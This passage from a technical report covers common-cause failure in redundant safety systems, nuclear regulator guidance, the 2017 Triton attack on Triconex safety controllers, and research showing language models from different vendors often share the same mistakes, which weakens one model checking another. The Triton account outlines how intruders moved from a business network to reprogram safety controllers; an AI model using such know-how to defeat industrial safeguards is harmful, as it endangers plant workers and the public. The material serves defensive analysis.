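They think a C of one in ten million could be plausible for shared faults alone, but they suggest 0.00001 so that C also covers any other link between the assessor's doubts. This makes the total about 0.00002. In the example above, even this C would be too small, because the linked doubts add 0.0000225. The assessor has to justify C as carefully as the other two numbers.

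C also limits how low the total can go, much as β does for redundant hardware. If pA and pB both fell to 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about 0.00001.

Littlewood and Povyakalo found that assessors can also deal with linked doubts if they "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.0001 can be at least 85% confident that the joint PFD is below one in 100 million, however the doubts are linked. But this method gives no limit on the joint PFD for the other 15%. If it were 0.001 in those cases, the average joint PFD would be about 0.00015, which is 15,000 times the claimed one in 100 million.

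### US policy on digital protection systems

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long assumed that a software fault can disable every redundant channel at once. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) traces concern about common-cause failures in protection systems to the mid-1960s. Under a 1993 policy, applicants for a digital protection system had to assume that such a failure coincided with each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse backup that was unlikely to fail from the same cause.

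The NRC's guidance for reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), lists what can make redundant digital channels vulnerable: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unnoticed dependencies or interactions. Two separately written programs would still meet the first condition if they came from the same set of requirements. The guidance also quotes a rule that a plant must have two independent ways of controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles, and that one of them must use control rods.

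The Commission revised the 1993 policy in May 2023, and Veil (2023) issued the new text to staff that July in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. Applicants may now use risk-informed arguments to try to show that an assumed common-cause failure would add little risk, or that measures other than diversity would prevent it or limit its effects. If the failure is risk significant and applicants do not show that the other measures are adequate, they must still provide a diverse backup. Operators may start the backup by hand if there is time, and it need not be safety-grade if its quality is good enough.

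The control room must also have displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted to allow risk-informed arguments for this requirement too, but NRC staff considered that impractical. The final policy lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant's design is comparably safe.

Applicants still can't multiply small estimates of software failure because, according to Dorman, there is too little experience to quantify the probability of a digital common-cause failure with confidence. Instead, they have to use a deliberately high value, called a bounding value, and calculate how much the risk to the plant would rise. For example, suppose an event that needs the digital system occurs once in 1,000 years, and the plant's other defences fail in one such event in 1,000. Even if the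 digital system always failed, it would add at most one core-damage accident in a million years. This result depends on the other defences, so the applicant has to show that the same fault can't disable them.

For the systems most important to safety, NRC staff said they would not accept a numerical claim that better design had made the software failure less likely. The NRC also tells reviewers not to rely only on an existing method for measuring how much diversity a system has, because nobody has benchmarked that method.

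### Ceilings on claims in the UK

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells inspectors in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) that claims for common-cause failure should generally be no better than one failure in 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system. Littlewood and Rushby based their value for C on such limits. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) adds limits for software.

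| Claim | Best PFD normally accepted |
|---|---|
| A computer-based system without a special justification | About 0.3 |
| Several low-integrity computer-based systems together | About 0.1 |
| One computer-based safety system with a full justification | 0.0001 |
| Common-cause failure in a complex or novel system | 0.001 or 0.0001 |
| Common-cause failure in a simple system | 0.00001 |

The second limit, which covers systems such as ordinary plant controls, is stricter than the rule for process plants. IEC 61511 lets an analyst credit two control system functions with a factor of 10 each, for a total of 100, while ONR expects a total of about 10. ONR is stricter because several small claims can combine into a large one even though shared software faults are hard to rule out.

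Two computer-based systems at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would have a joint PFD of 1 in 100 million if they failed independently. The common-cause limit allows a joint PFD no lower than 1 in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher. Where the functions most important to nuclear safety require diverse systems, ONR also expects at least one of those systems not to be computer-based.

In *Safety systems* (2024), ONR advises inspectors to look for at least two redundant means of protection when the combined PFD must be between 0.01 and 0.0001. The owner must also show that common-cause failures are small compared with the PFD claimed. The pair of shutdown valves described earlier, with a β of 10%, had a PFD of 0.00105, 91% of it from shared failures. The pair would not pass if the owner claimed a PFD of 0.00105, but it might if the owner claimed only 0.01.

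ONR intends these principles as guidance for inspectors, not as design standards. An owner with exceptionally good data may argue for a better common-cause figure than the limits allow. ONR is revising the principles and, according to its *Consultation Document* (2026), planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026. The draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* includes a principle on common-cause failure with no numerical limit. According to that principle, the possibility of such a failure limits reliability, however many redundant trains there are.

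### What a second principle costs

A second channel that can shut down the plant can also do so when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby compare missed demands with false shutdowns by multiplying the rate of each by its cost. Suppose a demand occurs once in ten years and missing it costs £100 million. With a PFD of 0.001, channel A alone leaves an expected loss of £10,000 a year. Adding a second channel that brings the PFD down to 0.00002 reduces this to £200. But if the second channel also causes a £50,000 false shutdown every five years, that adds £10,000 a year, slightly more than the £9,800 it saves.

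Simplicity also helps limit the cost of false shutdowns. If the second channel has a 1% chance of containing a design fault that would cause one false shutdown a year, the expected cost is only £500 a year. Hardware failures would add to that. False activations also matter for safety, since the NRC treats them as events that can themselves start an accident.

*Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes diversity as the main defence against common-cause failures in digital reactor protection, but adds that it makes the system more complex and may miss some systematic faults. Any logic that connects the two channels can become a new shared cause of failure.

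Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Engines lost power because the tanks that fed them had run empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled fuel transfer, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but it had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate, simpler device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended that the simpler device always be able to trigger the warning.

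Maintenance crews also have to learn a second technology, and the Norwegian researchers warned that this gives them less practice on each kind of device. A small increase in errors can cancel much of the benefit of a simple design. Suppose the simple channel has a 1% probability of imperfection, but crews leave it switched off 2% of the time, independently of the complex channel's failures. The limit on the joint PFD then rises from 0.00001 to about 0.00003, and two thirds of it comes from maintenance errors, which a proof that the design is perfect would not reduce.

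## The Triton attack on a triplicated safety controller

The shared causes described so far, such as plugged pipes and mistaken specifications, were accidents. In 2017, intruders created one deliberately by putting malicious code, known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes it as the first publicly known malware to target safety instrumented systems (SIS). The US indictment does not name the plant. Hart Energy identifies it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea coast of Saudi Arabia, and reports that the British government also placed the plant in that country.

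### From the business network to the safety controllers

Much of the public account comes from the indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute affiliated with the Russian Ministry of Defence. A grand jury returned the indictment in June 2021, and prosecutors unsealed it in March 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* states that an indictment is only an allegation.

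According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the intruders entered the company's business network in May 2017. The indictment does not explain how. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin’s War* (2022) attributes the attack to phishing (tricking staff with fraudulent messages).

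The intruders used stolen credentials and a server that stored plant data to get from the business network to an engineering workstation, a computer for configuring controllers. The workstation belonged to the plant's ordinary control system but was also connected to the safety controllers, which were Schneider Electric's Triconex product. These controllers supervised burners and sulphur recovery, so a malfunction could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas.

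Each controller had a physical key switch. Engineers were supposed to turn it to "program" before loading new code and turn it back afterwards, but some of the switches were left in "program" while the plant was running.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) dates the attacks to June and August 2017. In June, the intruders put an early version of Triton on one controller, and within minutes the plant went into an emergency shutdown. They returned in August with a version customised for that model of controller. This version reached other controllers within hours and led to a second shutdown. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, a joint advisory from three US agencies, says the refinery was down for several days. The investigation that followed exposed the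 intruders and their code, but they still got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

### A shutdown caused by bugs

Dark Reading credits the controllers' safety features with catching the malicious code. The FBI says more specifically that several controllers detected an anomaly caused by bugs in the malware, and the plant went to a safe state. The two accounts are compatible, since the controllers reacted to a malfunction as they would to a failing circuit and shut the plant down as designed.

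That is weak evidence that they would have stopped a version without the bugs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the conspirators designed Triton to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing to work normally. Self-tests that look for broken hardware are not designed to detect a program that runs smoothly but does the wrong thing.

After the first shutdown, the intruders kept their access and came back with a better version of the malware. Unlike random hardware faults, attackers can adapt, which is one reason a plant's history of safe shutdowns is weak evidence of how the next attack will go.

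### What the intruders intended

Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the incident, assessed with "moderate confidence" in December 2017 that the intruders were developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident (quoted in Security Affairs' *New Triton malware detected in attacks against a Critical Infrastructure operator*). According to Tripwire's summary of the reasoning, the intruders could already have shut the plant down through their access to the ordinary control system, but they went on to the safety controllers. Wylie similarly argues in *TRISIS Takeaways* that even inside the safety controllers, there were simpler ways to cause a shutdown than installing a tool for keeping access.

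Dragos was more cautious in its first report and considered a shutdown the most likely result of tampering with an SIS, because causing damage takes detailed knowledge of the plant, including which hazards have no mechanical protection. But Dragos did not have the files containing the replacement logic, so it could not determine what that logic would have done. Its chief executive later called Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people", SecurityWeek reported.

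The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) describes it as very likely that someone had also developed code to disrupt the ordinary control system at the same time, although the agency had not found that code. If it existed, the intruders could have created a dangerous condition and disabled the protection against it in one operation.

The intruders did far more work than a shutdown required, which is fairly strong evidence that a shutdown was not their only aim. There is weaker evidence that they planned to kill people, because having a tool to control the safety system doesn't show how they intended to use it.

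The United States sanctioned the research institute in October 2020 (CNN, 2020), and Gladkikh and two of the institute's leaders in March 2022. Prosecutors also allege that in 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computer systems of the company that owned them.

### Three processors, one program

A Triconex controller has three processor modules that vote 2oo3. According to Dragos, all three run the same logic and vote on the outputs every cycle. If one module disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. This works well against a flipped bit in one module's memory, because the other two still have the right value.

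But the vote only compares the modules' outputs with each other. If an intruder could change only one module, the other two would outvote it, but the normal way of programming the controller loads the same program into all three. If that program is malicious, all three produce the same wrong output and the vote is unanimous. The two faulty controllers described earlier had the same weakness because they shared a program. Their fault was a mistake triggered by an unusual input, whereas an intruder can choose both the fault and when it takes effect.

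### Why β does not cover an intruder

Estimates of the beta factor (β) come from accidental failures or from judgements about them. A β of 2% for a pair of processors helps predict the next accidental failure, but an intruder will look for a way to disable both processors.

Suppose each of three processors has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001, and β is 3% after the IEC multiplier for 2oo3 voting. Shared hardware failures then contribute 0.00003 to the PFD of the group, and separate failures add little. If an intruder's program disables the controller for one day in ten years and demands arrive at random, that adds 1/3,650, or about 0.00027, which is nine times as much. Reducing β to zero or using processors that fail a tenth as often would not change the 0.00027.

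Even this calculation is too favourable, because it assumes that the intruder leaves the timing of the demand to chance. An intruder who also controls the ordinary control system can raise the pressure while the SIS is disabled. The SIS is then certain to fail, so the relevant figure is how often such an attack succeeds.

In the vessel example, accidents get past both the controls and the SIS once in 1,000 years. If an intruder defeated both once in 500 years, the total frequency would triple, from 0.001 to 0.003 a year. An SIS ten times as reliable would reduce the accidental part to 0.0001 a year but would not change the 0.002 from attacks.

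The figure of once in 500 years is invented, and no owner could calculate a real one from maintenance records. The frequency of attacks depends on who wants to attack the plant, what resources they have and how they respond to its defences. A long period without attacks is poor evidence about the next year if a new group has just become interested.

Joint failure rates calculated from the difficulty function have the same limitation, because they weight inputs by how often they occur in normal operation. If two programs both fail on the same one input in a million, the calculated rate is very low, but an intruder who finds that input can supply it every time.

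Some of the defences in the β checklist also hinder intruders, but they earn points for their effect on accidental failures. Environmental testing, for example, earns points because it shows that heat and vibration are unlikely to disable both channels, but it does not stop malicious code. A system can therefore be assigned a low β even if a single workstation can reprogram every channel.

### The key switch

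The controller's key switch was a simple barrier. Dragos explains that nobody can make arbitrary changes to the controller's logic while the switch is in the "run" position. Turning it takes a person standing at the cabinet, so an intruder on the network cannot do it. The switch was therefore independent of the computers that the intruders controlled, but it protected the controller only if somebody turned it back to "run" after every change. The padlock missing at Buncefield was also a simple device that depended on people using it habitually.

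The switch also has to be in the right position before an attack. Wylie warns that its modes are effective against a first infection but do nothing once an attacker has compromised the controller. Turning the key to "run" after discovering an intruder therefore does not prove that the controller is safe.

The FBI recommends formally controlling changes to the key position and regularly auditing the keys. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that staff should remove and secure the key. Both also recommend an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. The alarm would have helped with the switches left in program mode in 2017, but those screens are part of the ordinary control system, which the intruders had also entered. A lamp wired directly to the switch would be harder for them to suppress.

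### Separate networks

Anyone who controlled the engineering workstation could reach both the ordinary control system and the safety controllers, so the two layers were no longer independent, even though they had different processors.

Dragos compares ways of connecting an SIS to the rest of a plant. In the closest integration, the SIS and the control system share a network, and anyone who gets into it may be able to attack the SIS directly. A stricter design puts the safety controllers and their workstation behind a firewall that lets data out but blocks changes, so an intruder also has to find a weakness in the firewall. Some owners go further and use a link that physically carries data in only one direction, or a completely separate safety network.

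Separating the safety network means that engineers have to walk to the safety workstation to change a program, although Dragos notes that such changes should be rare. Complete separation also prevents the owner from using the safety sensors' readings for ordinary control, but this restriction may improve safety, given the risks of sharing sensors.

A network that looks separate on a drawing can still have other connections. Engineers carry laptops and memory sticks between systems, and somebody may add a temporary link for a contractor and forget to remove it. Dragos reports that safety systems often have more connections than their operators realise. The FBI therefore advises owners to keep engineering workstations off every network except the safety network and to scan any storage device before using it there.

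### Protection without a program

A spring-loaded relief valve has no software, so an intruder on the network cannot reprogram it. Suppose an intruder defeats both the vessel's controls and its SIS and raises the pressure. If the relief valve has a PFD of 0.01 and is large enough for the flow, it prevents a burst in 99 of 100 such attacks. Without the valve, every such attack would burst the vessel. CISA likewise warns that an attack on both the process and the safety system could cause physical harm unless additional safety mechanisms are present.

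The condition about flow matters because designers size a relief valve for the accidents they expect, and an intruder may be able to combine conditions they considered too unlikely to include. Some hazards have no equivalent device, such as unburnt fuel collecting in a furnace, which burner controls have to prevent. For a hazard like this, the owner may need a hard-wired trip, a circuit that cuts off the fuel without any programmable parts.

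An owner deciding where to put mechanical protection can therefore depart from the usual layer of protection analysis (LOPA) and ask what could happen if an attacker used every programmable device in the plant against it. A non-programmable layer adds most in scenarios where nothing else would then prevent the harm, even if the calculated risk from accidents is already low.

### A different vendor

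Replacing Triconex with another make would probably not have protected the plant. Dragos argues that the intruders wrote Triton for Triconex because the plant used it, and would have written it for another vendor's product if the plant had used that instead. The FBI warns that a similar attack is possible against other safety systems, and SecurityWeek reports that the group later targeted sites that used different safety systems.

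Adding a controller of a different make alongside the first is more useful. If either controller can shut off the feed, an intruder has to defeat both without triggering either. CISA assessed that Triton took an extended effort to develop, and its bugs still caused two shutdowns. Attacking a second controller would take more work and create more opportunities for such mistakes.

Using two different controllers has a real benefit, but multiplying the probabilities of defeating each one would overstate it. The attacker brings the same skill, access and time to both attempts, and a group that can defeat one controller is more likely than most to defeat the other. If engineers program both controllers from the same workstation, an intruder who compromises it can reach both. The voting arrangement also matters, because disabling one controller defeats a 2oo2 pair.

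### Security requirements and later advisories

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, published the year before the attack, requires the owner to carry out a security risk assessment of the SIS. The assessment must cover deliberate attacks on hardware and programs, and human errors with a similar effect. The design must provide the necessary resilience against the risks identified. The standard leaves the detailed methods to other documents, including the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems.

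Part 3-2 of IEC 62443 requires owners to divide their equipment into zones and protect the connections between them. Safety equipment must be in a zone physically or logically separate from everything else. If the owner cannot separate it, the whole zone counts as safety-related and needs the same care as the safety equipment. By this rule, a workstation that can reprogram both control and safety equipment would bring the control system into the safety zone.

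The series also has four security levels, which, unlike safety integrity levels (SILs), describe the threat a system should withstand. They range from casual or accidental misuse at level 1 to a highly motivated group with extensive resources and specialist knowledge at level 4. One scale cannot be converted into the other, so a SIL 3 certificate gives no information about resistance to a group like the one that attacked Petro Rabigh.

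CISA's later and more complete analysis found that Triton exploited a vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products, although Dragos had written in December 2017 that it did not rely on any inherent vulnerability in them. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned in March 2022 that plants were still using older versions. The correction was necessary, but the larger weakness was that the controllers accepted programs from a workstation the intruders had taken over.

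Newer controllers accept a program only with a digital certificate that confirms which computer sent it. CISA calls this a stop-gap at best, because the certificate is on the programming workstation, where an intruder may be able to use it. CISA mainly advises using several defences and keeping attackers from reaching the controllers.

### Buying control and safety from one supplier

Many suppliers sell the ordinary control system and the SIS as one integrated package. According to Dragos, this saves owners money on wiring and support and lets operators see safety data on the same screens as everything else. An integrated package may also have a safer connection than one the owner builds between two suppliers' products, because the supplier can design and test it once for all its customers.

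The objection to integration is that the two layers share more. The same engineering tool may configure both, and the same accounts may give access to it. Layers from one supplier can still be reasonably separate if each has its own workstation, accounts and network. Using different suppliers does not separate the layers if one workstation can reach both, as the connection at the Saudi plant showed.

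Separate workstations do not remove the supplier as a shared cause. The second indictment in the Justice Department's March 2022 announcement alleges that between 2012 and 2014 three officers of Russia's Federal Security Service broke into the networks of companies that make industrial control systems and hid malware in legitimate software updates. Through this and other methods, they allegedly installed malware on more than 17,000 devices.

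That campaign did not target safety controllers. But a plant that gets updates for both layers from one supplier could install malicious code in both by following its normal maintenance procedure. Updating the layers months apart would give the owner some time to notice a problem in the first, though an intruder can write code that stays inactive until both updates are installed. Using different suppliers removes that route, provided they don't build their products on the same software.

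## How often language models make the same mistakes

A company that wants a second check on a language model's output can easily buy another model from a different vendor, just as a plant owner can add a controller of a different make. The second model helps only if it fails on different inputs. Researchers can study shared failures more easily in models than in controllers, because they can test hundreds of models on thousands of questions with known answers and record which questions each model gets wrong.

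### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest way to compare two models is to count how often they give the same answer, but that depends mostly on how accurate they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions, because both are right on that many. At 50% accuracy, the minimum is 25%.

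Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and each question has one right option and three wrong ones.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 840 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 40 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 3 | 24 |
| Raw agreement | 81% | 86% |

Raw agreement rises by only five percentage points, although the models now fail together four times as often (a coincident-failure ratio, ρ, of 4).

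Researchers therefore look at the errors alone. In the second column, at least one model is wrong on 160 questions and both are wrong on 40 of them, so the rate of joint failure is 25%. On 24 of those 40 questions they choose the same wrong option, so their error agreement is 60%. Models that picked wrong options at random would still agree a third of the time. The usual correction for chance is:

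κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Here κ is (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.40. Goel and colleagues apply the same correction to overall agreement, using the two models' accuracies to calculate the agreement expected by chance.

When models vote, it matters how often their errors agree, because wrong answers win a vote only if they coincide. Agreement matters less for a pair of safeguards that can answer only "safe" or "dangerous", because whenever both are wrong, they give the same answer. The owner of such a pair needs to know how often both are wrong at once.

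The correction for chance assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found that different models' wrong answers coincide up to 3.2 times as often as this assumption implies. The paper therefore estimates the expected rate of coincidence for each question from the wrong answers of all the other models. This is a good way to find pairs that are unusually alike. But a pair that scores zero may still choose the same common wrong answers as the other models, so a zero does not show the independence an analyst needs before multiplying failure rates.

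Models can appear to share a mistake when the test itself is at fault. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on a test of over 12,000 questions and found that every pair shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. For six of those questions, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

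### Shared developers, architectures and accuracy

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the published answers of 349 models on HuggingFace's leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. It measured how much the errors of every pair of models agreed, then used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to that agreement when the other features stay the same.

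| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Average error agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Effect of the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

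Helm's questions have fewer options, which explains much of the difference between the two averages. κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.34 on HuggingFace and 0.40 on Helm.

By these estimates, choosing two models of average accuracy from different companies instead of the same one lowers their error agreement on Helm from about 62% to 60%. A difference in vendor is therefore a real but weak sign that two models make different errors. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The effect of a shared developer was about as small there and was not statistically significant.

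Models from different vendors can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Such models may be the equivalent of re-badged sensors, but a customer who buys access to a model usually can't check where it came from.

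A shared architecture has a somewhat larger effect among models on HuggingFace, but the estimate may include more than the effect of architecture. Smaller developers made many of these models by adapting a large company's base model, so two models with the same architecture may also have the same original training.

More accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, even if they come from different companies. Two Helm models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy are predicted to give the same answer in 74% of the cases where both are wrong. Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models may choose the same nearly correct answers.

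A more accurate pair of models can be safer even when its ρ is higher. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 30% of questions with a ρ of 1.5, and two strong models are each wrong on 5% with a ρ of 8. The weak pair fails together on 13.5% of questions and the strong pair on 2%. An analyst who assumed independence would predict 9% and 0.25%, so the relative error would be larger for the strong pair.

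### Three vendors' forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose outcomes were already known. A model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.74 and 0.75 between Gemini and the other two models. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left these correlations almost unchanged.

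If N forecasters have an average error correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With three models and an r of 0.77, that is about 1.2. (Spiro gives 1.3.)

Zero is the wrong baseline for these correlations, however, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, and two people independently make random forecasts that scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors have a correlation of 0.86, since both forecasts are too low whenever the answer is yes and too high whenever it is no. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research rather than the same 568 questions.

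The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus community's mean squared error was 0.084, about half the best model's, so many of the models' errors were avoidable, at least for people who could follow the news; the models received only a title and a background description.

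Changing the vendor also made little difference in rough numerical estimation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the errors in two answers from the same model and 0.59 between those from different models. Using a second model therefore helps, but at a correlation of 0.59, 30 answers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Errors were not distinguishably more alike between models of the same family than between models of different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found almost no difference between same-provider and cross-provider pairs when models act as judges.

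### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 12 providers on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper does not correct this figure for chance.

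They conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for a user who already knows which model is best. But the average model scored only 0.746, so the vote was clearly better than a model picked at random. If 15 models of that average accuracy failed independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. The vote achieved about 0.41 of the possible gain, close to the 0.43 that Nogueira and colleagues found for groups of three AI-written programs.

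At least one of the 15 models chose the right option on 98.4% of the 305 questions. Fifteen people guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so this figure does not by itself support Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively know the answer and voting fails to extract it. If models this accurate failed independently, all 15 would be wrong on about one question in three billion, but they were all wrong on five, or one in 61. Two of those five may not reflect shared ignorance, because one needed a document that the models did not receive and the other was ambiguous.

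Luck of this kind probably also explains part of a result in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models. When a set of difficult science questions was multiple-choice, at least one model answered almost every question correctly. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, they all failed on some of them. On open-ended tasks, correlations between pairs of models also understated how often all the models failed, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. A buyer who measures only pairs will therefore overestimate the protection from a larger group, much as an engineer would by assuming that a shared cause that disables two channels usually leaves the third working.

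Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests capability matters more than vendor. But this comparison uses raw agreement, so two accurate models look similar because both are usually right.

### A measure based on compression

Tieman and Markou looked for a better sign of independence than whether two models come from different providers. They gave 38 models from 20 providers the same 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke or a title, and collected 50 responses to each prompt from each model. Then they measured how differently each pair of models wrote.

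Their measure uses a file compressor, which shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two responses share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one. With C for the compressed length of a text, x and y for the two responses and xy for the two joined together, the distance is:

distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

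For example, if the responses compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,900 bytes together, the distance is (1,900 − 1,000)/1,200, or 0.75. Two identical responses would have a distance near zero.

Length and the mix of characters also affect the measured distance. To remove these effects, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response, which preserves both but destroys the order, and measured the distance again. They used the shuffled texts to predict each pair's distance and subtracted the prediction from the actual value. A positive remainder means the two models organise their text more differently than length and characters would suggest. The adjustment is essential because, with accuracy held fixed, pairs with a larger unadjusted distance shared slightly more wrong answers rather than fewer.

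The models then answered questions from ten unrelated benchmarks. For each of the 703 pairs of models, Tieman and Markou calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong, and corrected this rate for chance. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) when accuracy and similarity of meaning were held fixed.

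The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the remaining differences in rank between pairs. It shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 with two stronger methods of comparing meaning. A version of the measure that removes each model's individual habits gave about −0.25 to −0.28 with all three methods, so the link does not depend on using a weak method of comparing meaning.

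Without those controls, the average κ fell from 0.167 among the 20% of pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 among the 20% that wrote most differently, so even these pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce.

Tieman and Markou also used the measure to choose groups of five from 38 models, out of 501,942 possible groups. They took the 200 groups with the most diverse writing and compared their majority votes with those of equally capable groups.

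| Per 100 questions | Diverse groups | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct majority | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong majority | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The diverse groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers. This is useful because the measure requires no answer key or vendor information, but the improvement is a factor of about 1.1, whereas one safety integrity level represents a factor of ten. The benefit also depends on the voting rule. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups mainly left more questions unanswered.

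### Causes that nobody has isolated

These studies relate models' answers to facts that outsiders can observe, such as who made a model and how accurate it is. None compares training corpora, which commercial developers seldom publish. Spiro suggests that the models make similar errors because they learned from much of the same public internet, were fine-tuned on similar human feedback, or have similar architectures, but does not test any of these explanations. Tieman and Markou think that training data and methods have converged, but call this an "intuition".

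Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated the likelihood of "yes" in much the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. This is indirect evidence that the models may have learned common human biases from human-written training data, in which case a human reviewer could share some of those biases. But the correlation is based on only five subject areas and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

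Models that share no text could also make the same mistakes if some questions are harder than others, as can happen with separately written programs. Goel and colleagues tested whether harder questions explain why more accurate models make similar mistakes, and found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty.

Features of the test can add to the overlap. Bradley found that GPT-4o often strongly preferred one option even without seeing the question, so the wording of an answer can be enough to attract a model. Models may also favour particular answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that this was the largest pattern shared among 24 models beyond overall skill, although the pattern depended mostly on one very small model. Mistakes in the answer key seem less important overall than Bradley's seven questions might suggest. In the study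 of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the items, and removing them changed the average error by about 5%.

A vendor's statement that it used different training data is weak evidence that its model makes different mistakes, and shared mistakes do not prove that two vendors used the same data. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate corpora and compare their errors. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse either, even with Mamba, which is quite unlike the transformers behind most language models.

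### Test questions and hazards

A safety check usually asks for a verdict, such as whether an action is dangerous, instead of a choice among several answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, came closer to this by having 15 models judge whether claims were true. They counted the false claims that both models in a pair accepted. With p₁ and p₂ as the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and r as the correlation between their errors:

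P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

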